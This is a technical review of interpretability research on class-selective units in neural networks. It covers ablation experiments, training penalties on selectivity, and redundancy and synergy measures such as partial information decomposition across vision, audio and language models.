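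The experiment used five copies of AlexNet, trained on Places from different starting weights. A simple classifier was trained to predict which class a unit's removal would damage most from the unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. It was trained on units from the last convolutional layer of three copies and tested on those of the other two. Two more classifiers were trained and tested in the same way, one using class correlation and the other concept alignment. The average of the three classifiers' predictions was also tested.

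| Information about the unit | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Concept alignment | 38.67% |
| Class correlation | 38.28% |
| Class selectivity | 38.08% |
| All three together | 39.06% |

Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so every property gives a lot of information about which class removal will damage. But the predictions were wrong for about six units in ten. Some of these errors may come from noise in the measured damage, since two classes can lose almost the same amount.

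Zhou and colleagues say that concept alignment outperforms the other two properties, but the differences are too small to establish a ranking. AlexNet has 256 feature maps in this layer, so the two test networks have 512 between them. The percentages correspond to 198, 196, 195 and 200 correct predictions.

The classifier also has an easier task than always naming the preferred class. It can learn from the training examples that removing units selective for bedrooms tends to damage the youth hostel class, for instance, and predict youth hostels for similar units in the test networks. The result shows that selectivity helps to predict which class is damaged, but not how often the preferred class is also the most damaged.

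Other evidence suggests that the connection is unreliable. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, examined units that would be important to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to see what information they contain. These tend to be highly selective units. In the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, removing the most selective units did not consistently harm performance on the class they were selective for. In an ordinary LeNet-5, Gao and colleagues likewise saw no clear link between class preference and the damage done by removal.

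### How far the two findings are compatible

Zhou and colleagues say that their results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Both found that removing selective units does no more overall damage than removing other units, and sometimes does less. Zhou and colleagues add that removal can severely damage a few classes without this showing in the overall figure.

Morcos and colleagues' ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, so damage to a few of them could easily have gone unnoticed in its overall accuracy. In their two ten-class networks, such damage should have been visible unless other classes improved by a similar amount. Using the loss instead of accuracy doesn't remove this difference between the networks, because the loss is also an average over the test images.

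Leavitt and Morcos attribute the stable overall accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' experiments to gains in other classes that offset the losses. Zhou and colleagues describe these gains as slight and limited to a few classes. For most of their units, the more important reason for the stability seems to be that overall accuracy is averaged over hundreds of classes.

Batch normalisation may better explain the CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured their correlations in an AlexNet without it. When Zhou's group added it to all five convolutional layers, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit did less damage to the class it affected most.

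They saw a greater effect with dropout, which randomly switches off units at each training step so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. When they applied it to half of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, the largest class damage fell sharply for all the units in that layer but rose in the layer before it, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower.

The damage done by removing a selective unit depends on how the network was trained. Units that are essential for recognising particular classes are easier to find in AlexNet without batch normalisation, so results from it may overstate how much a single unit matters in more recent networks.

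### The worst of 365 classes

The largest class damage is the worst of 365 class results, so it will usually show a loss by chance even if the unit has no connection with any class. Overall damage does not have this problem.

Suppose that removing a unit changes the network's answer from right to wrong on 2% of all test images and from wrong to right on another 2%, with the changes spread at random. Overall accuracy stays the same. With 200 test images per class, as in Places, a typical class loses about four correct answers and gains about four. The difference between losses and gains varies from class to class, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Of the 365 classes, the class with the largest drop would lose just over 4 points.

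This problem is worse on ImageNet because it has more classes and only 50 validation images per class. The same random changes would make the worst-affected class lose about 10 points.

Chance is still a poor explanation for the large losses on Places. For the worst class to lose 10 points by chance, the removal would have to change whether the network is right on nearly a quarter of all the images. That is implausible for a single feature map whose removal barely affects overall accuracy, and the worst class lost more than 10 points for over half of the maps in the last convolutional layer. Random changes also wouldn't tend to affect bedrooms when a bed unit is removed, or waterfalls when a waterfall unit is.

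But chance could distort the correlations. Removing a unit that affects many answers will tend to cause a higher largest class damage than removing one that affects few, even if neither is specialised. This may partly explain why the summed weights predict the largest class damage, since a filter with large weights can disturb the next layer more.

An experimenter could remove this bias by using half of the test images to find the most damaged class and the other half to measure its loss. Zhou and colleagues don't report this check, but they do compare single units with random combinations of units. Chance inflates the worst loss for these combinations too, and they still find that removing single units does more damage to the worst-hit class.

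### Selectivity for simpler features

Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity, and they caution that their findings may not apply to selectivity for visual features. One such feature is orientation, the angle of an edge or a set of stripes. Neuroscientists have long studied cells in the visual system that respond to edges at one angle and hardly at all to others.

According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found in 2018 that removing units with high orientation selectivity from convolutional networks reduced classification accuracy more than removing units with low orientation selectivity. Orientation selectivity was also correlated with how well the networks performed on new images.

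This is consistent with the results for class selectivity, because a unit can be high in one kind of selectivity and low in the other. A filter that responds only to vertical edges is highly selective for orientation but may respond about equally to every class. If the network depends on such filters, unit importance will rise with orientation selectivity and fall with class selectivity, much as Morcos and colleagues saw in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network.

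Depth can also confound this comparison, but in the other direction. Filters for simple edges are most common in early layers, where removing a unit tends to do more damage whatever it selects for. If an experimenter compared units from different layers, orientation selectivity would therefore look like a sign of importance. Only a comparison within layers can separate the effect of selectivity from the effect of depth.

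### Class-specific neurons in an audio network

In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (February 2026), Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono tested class-specific neurons in a network that processes sound. The network is a Vision Transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution. It had learned from recordings without class labels by predicting hidden parts of them. It has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

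Kawamura and colleagues measure how often a neuron activates, not how strongly. If p(c) is the share of recordings in class *c* for which the neuron's output is above zero, they divide each p(c) by the sum over all classes to get q(c), and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ q(c) · log q(c).

The entropy is 0 if the neuron activates for only one class, and about 2.3, the maximum for ten classes, if it activates equally often for all of them. A low value means high selectivity. The method excludes the least active 5% of neurons, keeps those with the lowest entropy (the lowest 1% in most tasks), and requires a high activation rate for the class in question. This avoids the flaw in the class selectivity index, which gives a perfect score to a neuron that activates for a single image.

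Class-specific neurons appeared for nearly every class in eight collections of speech, music and everyday sounds. The network had not been trained on these classes, so the neurons can't have developed to recognise them. They probably respond to features of sound that are more common in one class than in others. A neuron can therefore be selective for a class before the network uses it to recognise that class.

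To test whether such neurons matter, Kawamura and colleagues used a simple classifier that sorts recordings by the network's output. They compared the effect of setting the selected neurons to zero with the effect of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

The clearer result comes from recordings of actors expressing different emotions. Removing 22 neurons specific to both anger and happiness, only about 0.06% of the network, lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed it only slightly on the others. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the emotions.

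The result for music was different. Kawamura and colleagues removed 26 neurons that were specific to both classical music and jazz, two genres that the intact system classified perfectly. The main effect they describe is better accuracy on country and pop, while removing random neurons changed nothing. They suggest that the system had relied too heavily on the 26 neurons, which caused it to misclassify some recordings. The neurons evidently influenced the answers, but the result doesn't show that recognition of classical music or jazz depended on them. The collection has only 1,000 recordings in ten genres, so a few changed answers could visibly improve accuracy.

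The random control also doesn't rule out that the damage came from the neurons' activity rather than their selectivity. Kawamura and colleagues chose the class-specific neurons partly because they were often active for their classes, whereas random neurons may seldom be active for the same recordings, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. A stricter control would remove neurons from the same layers that are equally active for anger and happiness but also active for other emotions. If removing those did as much damage to anger and happiness, the neurons' activity would be the cause.

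## Training networks with less or more class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos changed how selective units became during training to test whether a network needs to learn selective units. Ablation can't show this, because it removes units only after the network has trained with them.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

Like BEAN, the training penalty of Gao and colleagues, their method adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

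loss = E − α · (1/L) · Σ m(l).

Here *E* is the usual classification loss, *L* is the number of convolutional layers, and m(l) is the average class selectivity index of the feature maps in layer *l*. A negative α penalizes selectivity, so training reduces it, and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1 and an average selectivity of 0.35, for example, the term adds 0.35 to the loss. Averaging within each layer first keeps the deeper layers, which have more maps, from dominating the result. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer because its units must be selective for one class.

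They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For every value of α, they trained 20 copies of each network from different random starting points.

### The effect on accuracy

All three networks kept most or all of their accuracy with far less selectivity than they normally develop.

| Network and images | Normal selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in accuracy (points) |
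|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | Not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

ResNet18 did best at α = −1, where its accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Its accuracy dropped below the original 51.57% only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. Selectivity itself may have been harmful, or the penalty may have improved accuracy on new images by reducing overfitting, as many penalties do. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with a different penalty of similar strength.

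Penalising selectivity helped mainly in the early layers. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised it only in the first three layers, ResNet18 improved and ResNet20 hardly changed. When they penalised it only in the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point at best and ResNet20 got worse.

Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest strength they tried. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5, and ResNet20 lost 5 points at α = 0.7. One possible cause was that many of ResNet20's units had stopped responding to any image. When Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with a version that lets a fraction of each negative sum through, all of these units responded again, but accuracy still fell. At α = 0.7, most of ResNet20's units were still active on over 80% of images, so they had not become selective simply by not responding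 to most images.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. However, the reductions in the selectivity index may overstate how much class preference the units lost, because adding a constant to a unit's output lowers the index without removing any class preference. The batch normalisation in all three networks can add such a constant.

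Another of their measurements suggests that this is only part of the explanation. For each unit in the two ResNets, they took the images that activated it most, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on Tiny ImageNet, and calculated the share that came from the most common class. This share also fell as the penalty grew stronger, even though a constant hardly affects which images activate a unit most. The units therefore did become less selective, but perhaps not by as much as the twentyfold drop in ResNet20's index implies.

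### Whether class preference moved into combinations of units

A network could also satisfy the penalty by spreading its class preference over several units. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for cats and dogs and 0 for everything else, while another outputs 2 for cats, 0 for dogs and 1 for everything else. Neither unit responds only to cats, but if the next layer adds their outputs and subtracts 1, it gets 2 for cats and 0 for everything else.

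Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of units in one layer that vary together with weighted sums in another. The CCA distance between two layers is zero if they contain the same signals in different mixtures. They used the distances between copies with the same α as a baseline, because even networks trained in the same way differ somewhat. The distances between penalised and ordinary networks exceeded this baseline at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

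The penalty therefore did more than recombine the same signals. But CCA detects any kind of difference, so this result can't show that the combinations became less selective.

Their other test measures this directly by searching each layer for the set of combinations of units with the highest average selectivity. The set had as many combinations as the layer had units, and they kept the combinations at right angles to each other so that they could not all pick out the same signal. The highest selectivity they could recover fell as the penalty grew stronger, so at least some class preference had disappeared instead of moving into combinations. But it was always higher than the selectivity of the single units, and in the last two convolutional layers it was about the same at every penalty strength.

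Some class preference must remain near the output, because each output is a weighted sum that should be highest for one class. An average over hundreds of combinations could also hide a few highly selective ones. The experiments show that a network can classify well when its single units have little class selectivity, but not that it can do so without any class-selective signals.

### Distorted and manipulated images

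In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos examined how selectivity affects a network's performance on altered images. Some alterations were natural corruptions such as blur and noise. Others were adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to make the network give a wrong answer.

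Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a summary of this research, reports that networks with less selectivity were more robust to natural corruptions but easier to fool with attacks. Rewarding selectivity made networks more resistant to attacks.

This complicates the conclusion that selectivity is unnecessary. Selective units may help a network withstand attacks, even if they are useless or harmful on ordinary photographs. However, rewarding selectivity also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

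### The first epochs of training

It is puzzling that networks learn selective units if they can do without them. To find out why they do, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, 2023) examines the first epochs of training, or passes through the training images.

They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tracked its selectivity in four successive blocks of layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It fell over the next few epochs in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

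At different points in training, they removed feature maps from each block, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the damage. In the first and third blocks, removing selective maps did more damage in the early epochs than later on, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. The trend was less clear in the second block. But in all of the first three blocks, removing random maps did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage of training. Only in the last block did removing selective maps do more damage.

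Ranadive and colleagues used the penalty to suppress selectivity in the first three blocks, with α = −20. When they applied it from the start, the network did significantly worse on both training and validation images, though they show how much worse only in charts. When they waited until epoch 5, it did almost as well as an ordinary network, and a delay of one epoch was enough to avoid the harm. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse with the penalty applied from the start than from epoch 5.

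One of their own experiments weakens their conclusion that selective units in the first epoch are critical to successful training. When they applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20. Missing the early rise in selectivity therefore did no lasting harm, although selective units may have formed later, once the penalty was gone. A network trained under the penalty for all 60 epochs never caught up.

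The strength of the penalty may also have caused some of the damage. At α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 6.9, so at the start of training the penalty can be nearly as large as the task loss. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also made the network worse, which suggests that strongly pushing selectivity in either direction is harmful at this stage. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would show whether selectivity has a special role.

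### How the two findings fit

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. ResNet18 did best on Tiny ImageNet at α = −1. At that strength, Ranadive and colleagues saw little difference between the penalised networks and the ordinary one, even when the penalty applied from the start of training. Starting that early did harm at α = −5 and beyond. The penalty likewise began to reduce ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet beyond about −3.5.

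Both studies therefore suggest that networks can work without much of their selectivity but may perform worse if training suppresses it strongly from the beginning. In the later study, the same suppression did little harm when it began after the first epoch. The values of α are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different images and Ranadive and colleagues did not suppress selectivity in the last block.

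The need for early selectivity may also depend on the task. ResNet20 lost only about 2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has just ten classes, when its selectivity was close to zero.

### Other ways of changing selectivity

Some recent studies of other kinds of network try to change what single neurons respond to. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tests topographic training, which encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, in vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. The training did not make neurons more monosemantic, meaning more devoted to a single feature. The measure of monosemanticity treats each class as a feature, so it may have missed neurons that respond to a texture or a part of an object. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) instead inhibits monosemantic neurons in language models that are already trained.

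In *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, Loverich (2026) assigns every filter in a convolutional network to a class before training. The network predicts the class whose filters are most active, as measured by their squared outputs. If the prediction is wrong, or correct by too small a margin, the training rule strengthens the active connections into the correct class's filters and weakens those into the filters of the highest-scoring wrong class.

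A filter can respond to classes other than the one it is assigned. The rule makes no change once the correct class is far enough ahead, so a filter assigned to dogs can keep responding to cats if the cat filters respond more strongly. This design relies on class groups to produce its answers, so it can't show whether an ordinary network needs selective units.

### Tests that an explanation could fail

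In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often accept an explanation of a network because it is intuitive. One example is saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical pictures, which means that these convincing pictures revealed little about what the network had learned.

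Leavitt and Morcos see a similar risk in explanations based on single neurons. The prediction that some neurons will show an important kind of selectivity is weak, because such neurons could exist without the network depending on them. They prefer to predict what removing neurons will do. If neurons that respond to curves are necessary, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for the more selective neurons. A strong hypothesis also includes an alternative, for example that removing a combination of units will lower accuracy more than removing any single one. They also recommend numerical measures over visual inspection. The UMAP colourings of Meyes and colleagues don't meet that standard.

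The training experiments don't show whether an ordinary network relies on its selective units, because a network trained with a selectivity penalty is a different network. The researchers who ran them sometimes draw a broader conclusion. Facebook AI compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it, and argues that researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons if networks without them can recognise cats just as well. But an ordinary network may well rely on its selective units, as Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet did on its waterfall unit.

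A neuron can also be easy to interpret without being class-selective. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if we think of mammals but two if we think of species. The penalty discourages units that favour one class, but a network trained with it could still have many units that detect fur, wheels or vertical edges.

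These objections don't weaken the case for testing, but they mean that a test should examine the feature a researcher attributes to a neuron and use the network the researcher wants to explain.

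## What removing one unit at a time misses

Most of the removal tests so far take out one unit at a time. This gives misleading results when units depend on each other. To measure such dependence, let D(S) be the damage from removing all the units in the set S at once. The interaction of units 1 and 2 is

D({1, 2}) − D({1}) − D({2}).

The interaction is zero if removing both units does as much damage as the two separate removals combined, positive if it does more, and negative if it does less. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applies the same formula to pairs of components in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and describes the values as non-negligible.

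### Two units with identical activations

Suppose units 1 and 2 both output 1 on every picture of trousers and 0 on every other picture. A neuron in the next layer adds their outputs, and the network recognises trousers when the sum reaches a threshold.

If the threshold is 1, removing either unit leaves a sum of 1, so accuracy on trousers stays the same, but removing both makes the network fail on every picture of trousers. If the threshold is 2, removing either unit is enough to make the network fail on all of these pictures, and removing the other does no further damage.

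The table shows the drop in accuracy on trousers, in percentage points. The last row is for comparison and has a threshold of 1 and two units that each respond to a different half of the trouser pictures.

| Case | D({1}) | D({2}) | D({1, 2}) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Threshold of 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Each unit covers half the pictures | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

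Removing a single unit does the least possible damage in the first case and the most possible in the second. But the units' activations, class selectivity and correlation with each other are the same in both cases. Only the threshold differs, and in a real network it depends on the weights and bias of the next layer.

The units are also exact duplicates in both cases. With a threshold of 2, the network fails without one of them only because its weights are fixed, and doubling the other unit's outgoing weight would repair it completely. Two units can therefore carry the same information even though the trained network fails if either is removed.

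### Units that are informative only together

Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, and two units that are either on or off. All four combinations of on and off are equally common. An image belongs to A if exactly one unit is on, and to B if both or neither are. This rule is called exclusive-or, and *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to illustrate synergy.

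Each unit is on for half of the images in A and half of those in B, so its class selectivity is 0. On its own, each unit carries no information about the class, but the two together determine it exactly.

Single ablation detects these units. With unit 1 fixed at zero, the network answers A whenever unit 2 is on, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing. Removing both units also gives 50%, so the interaction is −50. Single ablation can miss redundant units, though, and selectivity and single-unit information can miss synergistic ones.

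Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, distinguish three kinds of information that two units can carry about a target such as the class. Redundant information (R) is available from either unit alone. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is available from only one of them. Synergistic information (S) is available only from both together. If I₁ and I₂ are the mutual information of each unit with the target, and I₁₂ is that of the pair, then

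I₁ = R + U₁,
I₂ = R + U₂,
I₁₂ = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives S − R, so the measurements fix only the difference between synergy and redundancy. A pair of units with high synergy and high redundancy can give the same measurements as a pair with neither. Separating the two requires a definition of redundancy beyond these equations, as *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains, and researchers have proposed several. The number of terms also grows extremely fast with the number of units.

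Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both problems with two averages. The degree of redundancy is the average number of units that can each supply a piece of information alone. The degree of vulnerability is the average number of units whose individual loss would make it unavailable. For units X₁ to Xₙ and target Y,

redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(all units; Y),
vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other units) / I(all units; Y),

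where the vertical bar means "given that we already know".

Three identical units that each determine the class have a redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0. If the class is the exclusive-or of three units, the redundancy is 0 and the vulnerability is 3. Both values are 0 when any two of the three units determine the class but a single unit carries no information about it. Removing one unit then loses no information about the class, because the other two still determine it. Measuring each unit's own information and removing units one at a time could therefore both rate all three units as unimportant, even though together they determine the class.

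### Removing units in pairs

In 2019, Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy by removing pairs of neurons from the first hidden layer of their small, fully connected MNIST network. The layer's 20 neurons form 190 pairs. When removing both neurons did more damage than the two single removals added together, the researchers took this as a sign that each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other.

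Neurons 4 and 16 were the pair with the largest excess. With neurons 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of all the 6s, though it had classified them correctly when either neuron was removed alone. For neurons 5 and 10, the new errors on the digits 1 and 3 were close together on the t-SNE map, which suggests that each neuron could compensate for the loss of the other on particular ways of writing those digits.

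Two neurons removed together could also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for the separate removals. The MNIST test set has 892 fives, so this is a gain of 46 correctly classified images, instead of the 32 expected from adding the separate gains.

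Two neurons can have a positive interaction even if they detect different features. Suppose the output for the right class exceeds the next highest by 3, and removing either of two neurons reduces that lead by 2. The network still answers correctly if one is removed but not if both are, even though their effects on the output add up. One neuron might detect the loop of a 6 and the other its stem. After losing one, the network still has enough evidence to recognize the digit, but the remaining neuron doesn't detect the feature that the removed one did.

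Accuracy can also hide an interaction between neurons, because it cannot fall below zero for any class. Removing neuron 12 alone lowered accuracy by over 80 points on four digits, so removing a second neuron as well could not lower it much further.

An experimenter can avoid both problems by measuring the outputs instead of counting correct answers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for attention heads in a language model completing a sentence with the right name. Removing the three main heads together changed the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.28, close to the sum of their single effects, 0.30. Removing these three and their backups, eleven heads in total, changed it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their single effects, 0.67. A random set of the same size showed roughly no interaction.

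Testing the three main heads together reveals no sign of redundancy, because the backup heads can still take over. An experimenter who tests only combinations of units that already look important can therefore miss the redundancy.

Testing every combination of units soon becomes impractical. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* notes that checking pairs and larger groups can become "combinatorially expensive". The units in Meyes and colleagues' 2020 network form 299 million groups of three, and each group would need its own run through the test images.

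Every combination of neurons can be tested when the group is very small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests all 64 subsets of a six-neuron group associated with the word "an" before a vowel. It measures how far the model's next-word predictions diverge from those of the intact model. This divergence was between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever single neuron was missing, so the group tolerated the loss of any one member. The neurons contributed unequally but could partly replace each other, and the amount of redundancy varied between groups. The test removed most other neurons in the same layers, so it may not show how the six behave when the rest of the model is intact.

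### Ranking neurons by information

Another way to deal with redundancy is to rank the neurons by some measure and remove more and more of them in that order. If the measure reflects importance, removing the highest-ranked neurons first should do more damage than removing neurons in random order, and removing the lowest-ranked first should do less. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, prefer this cumulative ablation because removing a single neuron from a highly redundant network often has almost no effect.

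The experiments used only fully connected networks. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. The results are averages over 50 trained copies for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

For most of the results, they reduced each activation to one of two values, which for ReLU means active or silent. They then ranked the neurons by three measures:

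- entropy, which is highest when a neuron is active on half of the images;
- mutual information with the class;
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity, which compares how often a neuron is active on one class with how often it is active overall.

If p(t) is the share of all images on which the neuron is in state *t*, and p(t | c) is the share for class *c*, then

KL selectivity = the highest value over all classes *c* of Σ p(t | c) · log₂[p(t | c) / p(t)].

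With ten equally common classes, KL selectivity is 3.3 bits for a neuron active on every image of one class and no others, but only 0.002 bits for a neuron active on a single image out of 10,000. Both neurons would score 1 on the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, so a good result for KL selectivity may not apply to that index.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons across all layers of an MNIST network together, the measures were poor predictors of which neurons mattered. Removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more damage than removing random ones, and much more if the network had been trained with dropout. This happened because neurons in the first hidden layer individually carry less information than deeper ones, so the procedure removed them first, and the second layer lost the features it depends on.

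Ranking the neurons within each layer gave the opposite result in the ReLU networks. Removing the neurons with the most information or the highest KL selectivity generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing those with the least information generally did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of a Fashion-MNIST network, where removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than random removal.

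Leavitt and Morcos, citing a later version of this study, say the contrast is between removing single neurons and removing many. In the 2018 version, both results come from removing many neurons, but one uses a ranking across the whole network and the other a ranking within one layer. Amjad and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox. Combining data from different layers can cause the same kind of reversal in correlations between selectivity and damage.

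Cumulative ablation can still reveal importance that single ablation misses. In the trouser example with a threshold of 1, removing either unit alone causes no damage, however selective the units are. Because the two units have identical scores, cumulative ablation removes them one after the other and reveals the damage from losing both.

But some of the measures' success within layers may come from separating active neurons from silent ones. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons appeared to be active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing the rest made almost no difference. Any measure that ranks silent neurons last would do well in this layer.

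The fourth hidden layer was highly redundant. Disabling the network required removing about 250 of the layer's 500 neurons, the highest-scoring ones, but 100 of those were enough for full accuracy.

The results were unclear for networks with sigmoid activations (a smooth alternative to ReLU) or batch normalisation. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, so the layer-by-layer results may not apply to them.

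Amjad and colleagues also give three examples in which a ranking of individual neurons would fail:

- Every neuron in a layer may be most selective for the same easy class. The ranking then ignores whether the neurons can tell the other classes apart.
- Two neurons may have identical outputs that are highly informative. Both get a high rank, although either could replace the other if the outgoing weights were adjusted.
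- Two neurons may determine the class only through an exclusive-or. Both get the lowest rank for information, although together they determine the class.

### Removing synergistic and vulnerable neurons

In 2022, Proca and colleagues tested whether a network depends more on its synergistic neurons than on its other neurons. They trained small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, either to copy one of two inputs or to compute the exclusive-or of both. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer, then removed either the most or the least synergistic neurons first.

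Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage, especially in the exclusive-or networks. Training with dropout increased redundancy and made the networks more robust. Copying networks trained this way kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, but the exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

The comparison does not establish the cause. Proca and colleagues note that synergistic neurons may carry more information together than the others do individually. A silent neuron has no synergy, and removing it does no damage, so their synergy score may partly separate active neurons from silent ones. They also measured synergy with respect to the state of the next layer, not the class.

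Gutknecht and colleagues later tested whether a neuron's information about the class is related to the damage from removing it. They trained ten copies of a fully connected MNIST network and examined three hidden layers of five neurons each. For each neuron, they calculated its contribution to the layer's vulnerability, which is the information about the digit that no combination of the other neurons supplies. They then set the neuron to zero and measured the damage. The rank correlation between contribution and damage was 0.72 across all three layers and between 0.47 and 0.83 within individual layers, so depth can't account for the relationship.

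Weight size, activation statistics and the Taylor score largely failed to predict the damage from removing a single neuron in the same networks. This is some of the best evidence that the damage depends on the information a neuron has and the others lack. But layers of five neurons can't have much redundancy, and the result might be weaker in a layer with hundreds of feature maps.

Gutknecht and colleagues also explain why the match is imperfect. If a neuron's vulnerability is zero, the remaining neurons still hold all the information, but the next layer's fixed weights may not be set up to use it. Removing the neuron can then do a lot of damage, as in the trouser example with a threshold of 2. When they trained a layer with one random neuron switched off at each step, its vulnerability fell about a hundredfold. Removing a neuron from that layer then did less than 0.3 points of damage on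 average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in the ordinary networks.

### Important only as part of a path

Single ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is. Suppose unit A detects trousers and unit B only passes A's output to the rest of the network. Removing A, B or both makes the network fail on trousers, so each removal does 100 points of damage. Someone who looked only at B's damage profile might conclude that B recognises trousers.

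B is important in that the trained network needs it, but it is a mistake to credit B with A's contribution. Adding up the damage from removing each unit alone would also count the same loss twice.

The interaction is −100, the same as in the trouser example with a threshold of 2, where the two units contribute side by side. Removal alone therefore can't distinguish a chain from two units side by side. An experimenter could distinguish them by removing the first unit while holding the second at its normal activation, which would restore the network's answers only in the chain.

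*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) studies such chains in GPT-2 small by removing pairs of early MLPs (blocks of fully connected layers) and measuring their interactions. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In a pure chain, removing an earlier block takes away part of the later blocks' input, so every interaction should be negative.

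Four of the six pairs among the first four blocks fitted this pattern, but the third block had positive interactions with the second and the fourth. Removing the second block reduced the model's preference for correct years by 0.374, and removing the third reduced it by 0.517. Removing both reduced it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. Components can both form a chain and overlap in function. If a pair does both, the two effects partly cancel, so an interaction near zero doesn't show that the components are independent.

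### Redundancy in convolutional networks

Gutknecht and colleagues also measured redundancy in a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures of faces and reconstructs them. With a bottleneck of 128 neurons, the degree of vulnerability was practically zero in every layer throughout training, so losing any one neuron would have removed almost no information about the image.

We can infer little about feature maps from this, because the calculation treats each position in a map as a separate source, even though neighbouring positions have overlapping inputs. The target is also the individual image rather than its class. A pattern of up to 2,048 activations can distinguish every face in the collection many times over, so vulnerability would probably be close to zero in almost any wide layer, trained or not.

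*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) provides better evidence from Wide-ResNet-28, a convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It takes random chunks of neurons from the last hidden layer, which has 512 or 1,024 neurons. Weighted sums of the activations in a large enough chunk could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly.

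As the chunks grew, their test error eventually fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons in the chunk. The error of an average falls in the same way as independent measurements of the same quantity are added. The neurons therefore seem to be many noisy estimates of a smaller set of features, which would explain why removing one has so little effect.

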